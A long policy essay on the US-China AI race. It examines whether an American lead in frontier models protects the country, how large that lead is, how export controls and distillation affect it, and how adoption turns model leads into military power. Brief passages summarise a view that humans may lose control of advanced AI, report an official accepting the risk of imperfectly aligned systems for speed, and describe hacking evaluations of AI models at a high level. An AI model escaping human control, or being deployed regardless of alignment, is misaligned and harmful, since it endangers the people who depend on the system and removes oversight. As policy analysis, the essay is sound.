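# Does Leading in AI Keep a Country Safe? The Race with China, Acceleration and Safety as National Strategy

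## The argument that leading in AI keeps the United States safe

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's strongest general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military power. Many American politicians from both parties conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China. They make the race argument, which is that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would overtake it. The strategy that usually goes with this argument is acceleration, which means developing and deploying AI as fast as possible and removing rules that slow it. The main alternative is pacing, which means slowing the most advanced development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it.

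Many people who make the race argument also believe that the American lead itself protects the country. Whether they are right depends on several things going well in sequence.

### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its abilities are stored in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge amounts of data. A country's lead is the number of months a rival needs to match what that country's models can do today. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, puts the US lead over China at several months or more.

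Training such models takes compute, meaning chips and computing time, and so does running them each time a customer uses one. The best chips depend on Nvidia and a small group of other firms in the United States and allied countries. This gives Washington a kind of control it rarely has over software, through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad.

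Developers also differ in how much access they give to their models. Some keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese labs have often released strong models this way, though according to Anthropic they are starting to hold back their best. Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Keeping the weights private gives only partial protection, because others can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the same abilities, a technique called distillation.

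### Leadership as a goal and leadership as a defence

People who call AI leadership vital to national security may mean that it is a goal the government should pursue, like a capable navy, because armies, intelligence agencies and the economy behind them will depend on AI. Few people in Washington dispute that. Or they may mean that leadership itself protects the country, and that a larger lead protects it more.

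The difference matters when leadership competes with something else for money or time. A president who sees leadership as the defence, rather than as one objective among several, has much less reason to give up a month of the lead for better-tested models, or to spend some of the money on securing hospitals and power grids.

Officials switch between the two meanings without saying so. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the central policy document, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". On the government's web page for the plan, the phrase is "economic and security benefits". But a military benefit may or may not make a country more secure. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security advisor, went further in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, saying that America had to stay dominant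 in AI to "protect our economic and national security".

For the defensive claim to hold, American developers must have better models than Chinese developers. Those models must let American forces, agencies and companies do things with AI that their opponents cannot, and those abilities must stop attacks or make them less damaging. If each of these three steps were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of all three holding would be about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

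Any step in the argument can also fail even if the others hold. The lead in models may be too short to use, or rivals may benefit from American models without building their own. According to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 September 2026 that foreign actors, some of them based in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude in cyber, surveillance, influence and fraud operations.

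A country may also have better models but be slower to use them. Anthropic, which firmly supports keeping the US lead, describes this in one of its two scenarios for 2028. In that scenario, China's models are slightly weaker, but its government and economy adopt them faster, and democracies "enjoy no security advantages over China in AI, despite having developed the technology first".

Even a real advantage in using AI may not protect any particular person or organization. An air force that picks its targets faster does not protect a water utility with outdated software from hackers, and it cannot deter a criminal gang by threatening a capital city, as it could with a state.

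Some of the best arguments for leading in AI are arguments against being behind. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. That is a sound reason not to come second, but coming first would not necessarily keep intruders out, since they still have their older tools and will have a similar model some months later.

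A stronger version of the argument holds that a small lead is enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from the writings of people who hold it or lean towards it. In this account, AI systems take over AI research. Progress then depends on how good a country's AI already is, so any gap between leader and follower widens by itself. The leader uses its AI to invent weapons and defences, such as cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thought it plausible that if AI research sped up enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

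On those assumptions, the lead is worth almost any sacrifice. But the doctrine also assumes that whoever builds such a system can keep control of it, which Amadori and colleagues treat as central. Another group in their survey expects AI to take over a great deal of human work without ever producing a weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others. If they are right, a lead in AI is an ordinary advantage, like a bigger economy, and each step of the argument that it keeps a country safe still needs checking.

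### How the race argument became policy

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which gave American strategists a rival with a stated deadline. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the tasks people do. The Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for four years, from 1945 to 1949. The American lead in AI is a matter of months, so the comparison overstates it.

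Donald Trump returned to office two months after the commission's report. One of his first acts was to rescind President Biden's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Homeland Security News Wire also quotes Vance's warning that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the influence of the People's Republic of China.

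Members of Congress from both parties made much the same argument. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said when announcing a hearing in May 2025 that America should beat China by "outrace[ing] them in innovation", not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Lobbyists also invoked China to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, though the moratorium was at best indirectly connected to defending the country.

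The administration released its plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025, with 90 policy actions and three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. It opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The plan compares this contest with the space race, which it points out America won. The space race is remembered for the Moon landing, but AI has no obvious equivalent, and Anthropic, for one, objects that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line.

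Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered AI into a variety of military systems. He declared that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend it to do. Most versions of the race argument leave out the risks of hurrying, but Hegseth acknowledged and accepted them. However, he gave no estimate of either risk in that statement, and comparing them requires some estimate of both.

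In July 2026 Trump told CNBC, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race," as IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reported. On safeguards he said, "You need some guard rails, but you want to do as little as possible." In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of pacing AI development. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He repeated the line around 21 September in a social media post in which he opposed restrictions that could slow development but added "We will be careful", according to NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change'*.

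On 22 September, Trump took the argument to the United Nations General Assembly. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted the United States and China to open a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he also compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming.

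In the same speech he announced that the government would from then on call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The name covers all AI and does not mean that any system has reached superhuman ability.

"Whoever wins AI wins" is close to a tautology. Trump has not said what winning means, how long it lasts or what the winner would be safe from. He was clearer about policy. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the Assembly (RedState, *Trump*, 2026), and he left oversight to the Department of Justice. A week later, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

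### Supporters who want different things

The administration wants few new rules and trusts existing law enforcement to deal with problems. Others who share its aim of keeping America ahead disagree about how to do it, most sharply over export controls.

*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, states the defensive claim more bluntly than most official texts, saying that keeping the lead is "critical to deterring, and if necessary, winning war". The consultancy wants deregulation at home, quicker permits for power plants and data centres, and American AI sold to as many foreign customers as possible. It would use export controls sparingly because it expects them to hurt China less and America more over time, as Chinese firms develop substitutes for American technology. The paper says controls on general-purpose AI technology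 "may already have outlived their usefulness".

Anthropic concludes nearly the opposite. It thinks a shortage of compute holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close only by smuggling chips, using restricted chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic believes that if the US government stops these practices, it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In its favourable scenario, American labs make a major advance in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and the two countries reach that point neck and neck.

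Anthropic argues for a US lead partly on safety grounds. It says that when rivals are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a wide lead would ease both problems. Anthropic therefore wants the lead partly because it would make some rules easier to adopt, while Trump cites the lead as a reason for having few. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

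Anthropic gives less support for the claim that a lead protects the country. It does explain how a lead could help cyber defence, since American security teams could use better AI to leave attackers fewer ways into their networks. It also asserts, in a single sentence, that the "United States' overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression", but does not explain whom the advantage would deter, or from what. Anthropic has a commercial stake too, since measures that hold back Chinese labs hold back its competitors. It may still be right about compute, but its view of what the controls can achieve needs checking against other people's.

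### Critics of the race

Some critics deny that there is a race of the kind politicians describe. A piece carried by Homeland Security News Wire calls the idea of an AI race that America must win at all costs "fundamentally flawed as a descriptive matter and normatively defective", meaning that it is inaccurate and a bad guide to action.

Others accept that there is a race but think it endangers everyone. The people whom Amadori and colleagues group under the extinction doctrine largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. But they expect humans to lose control of AI, and then it would hardly matter whose laboratory built it. The scholar writing in The Conversation argues, less drastically, that an unregulated American industry threatens the United States more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would.

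Another group thinks Washington is competing over the wrong thing. They believe adoption, meaning how widely armies, agencies and firms use a technology, matters more than who invents the best model. Supporters of the US lead concede much of this. American Global Strategies expects the competition to depend largely on which power can innovate and win customers around the world fastest, and Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use sooner.

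## How large the American lead is and how it shrinks

Trump has said that the United States is "at least a year" ahead of China, while American experts have put the lead at about six months. Researchers who test the models estimate it at about three to ten months. Much of the disagreement among them comes from differences in the tests they use and the models they compare.

### Counting the lead in months

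To express a lead in months, researchers take the score of the rival's best model on a set of tests and count the time since one of the leader's models first reached that score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as of 3 December 2026 between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. Kimi was therefore 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, or about three months, because no better open-weight model had come out.

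The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. A measurement taken just after a big Chinese release will therefore be smaller than one taken just before it. By this method, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, was 95 days behind.

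The calculation also measures a past delay. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows how long Chinese labs will need to match it. Strategy depends on that future delay, and the past one is a good guide to it only if both sides keep up their current pace.

The amount of progress AI makes in a month also varies. When Kimi K3 appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind the best closed models, and at least four. He thought the gap had shrunk in months, but added that "the months are denser now". If AI improves faster each year, a constant six-month lead means a growing difference in what the models can do.

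### Why the estimates differ

Some of the longest estimates of the American lead come from the US government. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose name now has "super intelligence" in place of "AI", estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

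CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

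DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, the scores were 46 and 79 per cent.

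Developers can train models for public tests, either deliberately or by accident, when the questions appear in the training data. Once every good model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer show a gap between them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, but the centre committed to its list of tests in advance. Private tests are also the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work.

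Other groups use their own methods. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, based its estimate on the length of the tasks the models can handle, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model, which matched American models from December 2025 overall and from February 2026 in hacking.

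| Source | Date of estimate | Model that is behind | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
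| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 |

Estimates conflict on whether China is further behind in hacking than in general ability. Raschka's and Barry's figures suggest that it is, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

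The size of the American lead depends heavily on how difficult the task is. In Anthropic's tests, The Straits Times reports, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests near parity. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. It never ran code of its choice on the target, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41.

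Most of these figures also compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar numbers now because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December, about three months further behind than Kimi. But if Chinese labs now hold back their best models, as Anthropic believes, comparing open-weight models makes China look weaker than it is.

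Raschka points out that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so the American lead could be larger than his method shows. If an American lab finishes a model in March and starts selling it in June, his method misses three months of lead. It also misses any delay between a Chinese lab finishing a model and releasing it, which would make the American lead smaller. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

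None of the estimates in the table reaches a year. Trump could still be right if American labs have much better unreleased models, but he has not made that argument. Based on private tests, which are harder to game, an overall lead of about six to eight months looks more plausible than three.

The gap is longer for almost everyone except large companies and governments. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. Someone with a single server would have to use a smaller model, which scores ten points below the best on Mozilla's chart.

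### A large gap in chips

The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts the output of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured by total processing performance. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips, which adds to the American total.

These ratios compare what the two firms produce, not what Chinese labs can use, since those labs also have American chips. Anthropic cites a separate estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its restrictions, so the present ratio is presumably smaller.

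Even an elevenfold advantage in compute gives a shorter lead than one might expect. Models improve predictably as developers multiply the compute behind them, so the lead in time depends on how long compute takes to grow elevenfold. Suppose that the compute behind the best models, adjusted for better training methods, grows tenfold every year (a round number for illustration). A rival with one eleventh of the compute would be about 12 months behind, and a rival with one twenty-fifth about 17 months. Most measured gaps are about half that or less, so either China has more compute than the ratios suggest or its labs get more out of it.

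Some of the difference has innocent explanations. Chips used to serve customers are not training new models, and American companies have far more paying customers. Several American labs also use compute to discover much the same things separately. A follower can skip many failed experiments because it already knows what is possible.

Still, the researcher Nathan Lambert, whom 4o4-ai quotes, finds it "surprising" that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have.

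### How the lead leaks

Export controls are meant to turn the advantage in chips into a lasting advantage in models. The most important machines they cover are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. China has no access to them and cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip working. Chinese chipmakers still get older lithography machines, and servicing for them, through gaps in the rules that Anthropic wants closed.

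Smugglers get around the controls by shipping the chips to China. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on banned American chips.

A Chinese company can also legally rent chips in another country, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May. This is probably the easiest leak for Congress to fix, because large data centres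 are hard to hide and their owners want to keep buying American chips.

Distillation targets American models rather than chips. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies, send huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. This saves them much of the work of collecting good training data and learning which methods produce it. American companies can close suspicious accounts, but fraudulent accounts can look like those of the millions of honest customers they want to sell to.

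People disagree about how much distillation explains. Anthropic gives it much of the credit. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude for Kimi K3, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". He gives more weight to the model's size: 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at the time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also thinks distillation alone cannot explain how good the model is, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

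Distillation also has limits. It still takes a lot of compute, so tighter chip controls would weaken it. A model can also learn only from the answers its teacher gives, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. This may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse on the Chrome flaws than on general tests, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason.

Published research has long spread American AI methods abroad. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and labs everywhere built on it. The leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret, but universities still publish, employees change jobs, and a new product can reveal that an approach works even if its maker doesn't explain how. The US government could restrict some of these channels only by cutting American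 researchers off from one another.

American open-weight models, by contrast, no longer help Chinese labs much, because those labs already have better open models at home. Some American companies now build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes programming tools, based one of its models on a Chinese one. But open weights still shorten the American lead over everyone else. A country or criminal group with no AI lab can download a model a few months behind the best, if it has the hardware to run it. Sometimes it needs little hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

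Theft of a frontier model's weights would be the most abrupt leak. A thief with enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train, would have its full abilities at once, and the lead over that thief would vanish until the next model. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive.

### Whether compute turns into a lasting lead

Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 depends on a feedback loop as well as on plugging leaks. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better training methods, which get more out of each chip. As AI models take over more of the research, a lab with better models and more chips to run them on will improve faster still. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore "compounds" into a durable lead. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive relies on a more extreme version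 of this feedback.

The target is ambitious, even on generous assumptions. If the lead is measured by the age of the American model that China's best model matches, it can grow by at most one month per month. A lead of six months in December 2026 could therefore reach 24 months in June 2028 only if Chinese labs made no progress in between. For it to reach 12 months by then, Chinese labs would have to take 18 months to make the progress that American labs made in 12. A forward-looking lead, measured by how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best American model, could grow faster, because a sudden loss of chips would delay everything they had yet to build.

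If compute were already compounding, the gap should be widening. CAISI's data up to May 2026 show it growing, but The Decoder notes that it is roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from three months to four. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about a year, though I would not expect anyone to plan around a trend fitted to so few models.

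Compounding may have started too recently to show in these figures, since AI has only lately begun to do a large share of AI research. But The Decoder reports that Chinese developers also say their models are speeding up their research, so the feedback works for both countries. The United States would widen its lead only if its feedback were stronger than China's. Its advantage in chips is a reason to expect stronger feedback, but Chinese labs can also use American models for their research, and Anthropic says they do.

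Customers may matter as much as chips. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects closed labs to gain an advantage by training their models directly on user feedback, because developers that give their weights away see less of it. Customers also bring in revenue, which pays for further investment. Closed providers took 96 per cent of the model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited by Tom's Hardware.

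Fast followers have done well so far. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by December DeepSeek V3 nearly matched it on a set of tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek-R1 then rivalled OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. American chip controls were in force both times. Following is easier than leading as long as followers can see what the leader has built.

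Opponents of the controls, such as American Global Strategies, also argue that the controls push China to develop its own chip industry faster than it otherwise would. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip fund. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts.

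For the next two years, the evidence supports Anthropic's position. If Huawei's output falls from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's as projected, Chinese chipmakers are losing ground, even if the controls may have given them more reason to compete. But the projection ends in 2027, and a chip industry takes a decade or more to build. The controls could lengthen the American lead in 2028 and still leave China less dependent on American technology in the 2030s.

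## How a lead in models becomes military and economic power

A better model makes a country stronger only when people there put it to use. An armed force has to get access to the model, connect it to its own data and equipment, train staff, buy enough capacity and change the way it fights. China's forces have to do the same with their slightly older models. The advantage in the field therefore depends on how long each side takes:

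field advantage = lead in models + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the American lead is six months and both countries need a year to put a new model to use. American forces would be six months ahead in the field. If American forces needed 18 months and Chinese forces needed 12, the advantage would be zero (6 + 12 − 18 = 0). These adoption times are invented, but slow adoption can easily erase a lead of the size researchers measure.

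### How a short lead could be decisive

Being first gives a country abilities that nobody else has for a while. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that spies on foreign communications, has tested whether Anthropic's Mythos can break into highly protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A lead of a few months might be long enough to steal files or plant hidden access that remains after the lead is gone. Anthropic says new capabilities reach the field in weeks, and a Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

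Stronger models may also speed up research on materials, chips and weapons, which would turn a lead in AI into leads in other technologies. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with much newer technology beat Iraq's large army in a ground campaign of 100 hours.

The most extreme form of this power is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014). Against China, it would require a way to stop nuclear retaliation, including from submarines and mobile launchers. Some of the work might need only software, such as picking out submarines in sensor data or disabling command networks. But a missile shield needs factories, rockets and satellites. If a shield took three years to build and the lead was six months, China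 would have two and a half years to find ways around it using AI as good as the models that designed it.

Those who expect AI to give a decisive advantage reply that AI-run factories would also build much faster. That is possible, but then the outcome depends on robots and manufacturing, where China is strong. The United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union even when it alone had the atomic bomb, partly because it had few bombs at first. To be decisive, an advantage from AI would have to be larger than that one and quicker to use.

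### Where a model can get stuck

Most military and commercial uses of AI are less dramatic, and they can go wrong at any stage. The first stage is getting access to a model, which depends on the private company that owns it and sets the terms of its use. Governments can also block access. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation.

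Military users then need the model on classified networks, connected to the data they work with. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on such networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon also built Claude into Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and suggests targets. This made Claude more useful but harder to replace. When the Pentagon later wanted to remove Claude, those connections delayed the work, according to El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*, which cites the BBC. Such connections would also slow a switch to a better model.

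Training people to use AI takes time too. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a contractor says that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the order to drop Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

Procurement is slower than any of this. In 2026 the Air Force took seven weeks to turn a department-wide memo about AI software into its own order, which was less than a page long, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The memo was about removing software, but buying software involves many of the same layers of approval.

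Doctrine, an armed force's agreed way of fighting, also has to change. A model that suggests targets in seconds saves little time if commanders still take hours to approve each one. In the war with Iran, the Pentagon used a government version of xAI's Grok within Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. At that pace, the supply of munitions and the people who check targets may limit a campaign more than the model's quality does.

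Use at scale also takes a lot of compute, so here the American advantage in chips helps directly.

### Two theories of adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that these later stages have decided past contests between economies. He thinks a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy, rather than by dominating a new industry, as many strategists believe. This takes decades and depends more on a large number of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

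Ding's evidence includes the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemical science and synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes the American rise to machine tools and standardised parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another, helped by a broad system for training mechanical engineers.

Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern. He thinks the United States is better placed than China, which he believes has been better at producing new technology than at spreading it. But *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites his book in support of deployment at scale and concludes that China may be years ahead. Governments can use Ding's theory to decide what to measure, but people who accept it can still disagree about which country is winning.

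In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that armed forces need money and organisational capacity (the ability to retrain people, move budgets and give up established ways of fighting) to adopt a major innovation. Expensive innovations favour rich countries, but one that requires deep reorganisation can hurt the strongest military, because it has the most invested in the old methods.

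The United States and China both have the money, so Horowitz's theory implies that organisation is the likely constraint, but it doesn't clearly favour either country. American forces have recent combat experience and spend heavily on experiments, but they also have powerful services built around aircraft, ships and tanks. China's military is less attached to methods that succeeded in the past, but it has not fought a major war since 1979 and has had less chance to learn which of its new ideas work.

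### Britain and the aircraft carrier

The aircraft carrier, one of Horowitz's cases, is a good test of whether coming first is enough. In September 1918 Britain completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. The first American and Japanese carriers entered service in 1922, so Britain had a lead of more than three years, several times longer than the American lead in AI. Britain also gave some of that lead away by sending instructors to Japan in 1921 to teach naval flying.

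Britain then adopted its invention badly. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft until the late 1930s and cared more about land-based bombers. Many admirals still expected battleships to win battles and wanted aircraft mainly to find the enemy and slow it down. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from a single British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. Carrier attacks clearly worked, but Japan, not Britain, had organised to use them on a large scale. Thirteen months later, Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor.

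Horowitz's theory explains which navy led in aircraft carriers in 1941 better than the date of invention, which would have put Britain ahead. However, Britain also had less money than the United States and had to prepare for war with Germany, where carriers mattered less.

The atomic bomb is a counterexample. It was extremely expensive, but once the United States had built it, an existing bomber force could use it with little reorganisation. The value of an AI lead may therefore depend on the task. A small team of specialists can start using a better hacking or codebreaking model almost at once, but an army that wants AI to plan its supplies has to change the work of thousands of people, so a few months' lead in models will hardly matter.

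Both theories also come from technologies that could not install themselves. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that work like remote employees, using the same software and messages as everyone else. These systems would need much less integration than today's models. They could speed up adoption everywhere, but they could not sign contracts or authorise themselves to read classified files.

### Five races instead of one

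In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the AI contest between the United States and China into five races, and the race for the best model is only the first. They place the two countries as follows.

| Race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Narrow, fragile lead | Only months behind |
| Adoption by national security agencies | Slow procurement, no early access to new models | Structural advantage from close ties between companies and the military |
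| Adoption across the economy | Strong in software | Ahead in manufacturing and robots |
| Supplying the world's AI infrastructure | Concentrates on wealthy partners | Offers cheap, "good enough" systems to poorer countries |
| Race to the bottom | Tempted to cut corners on safety | Tempted to cut corners on safety |

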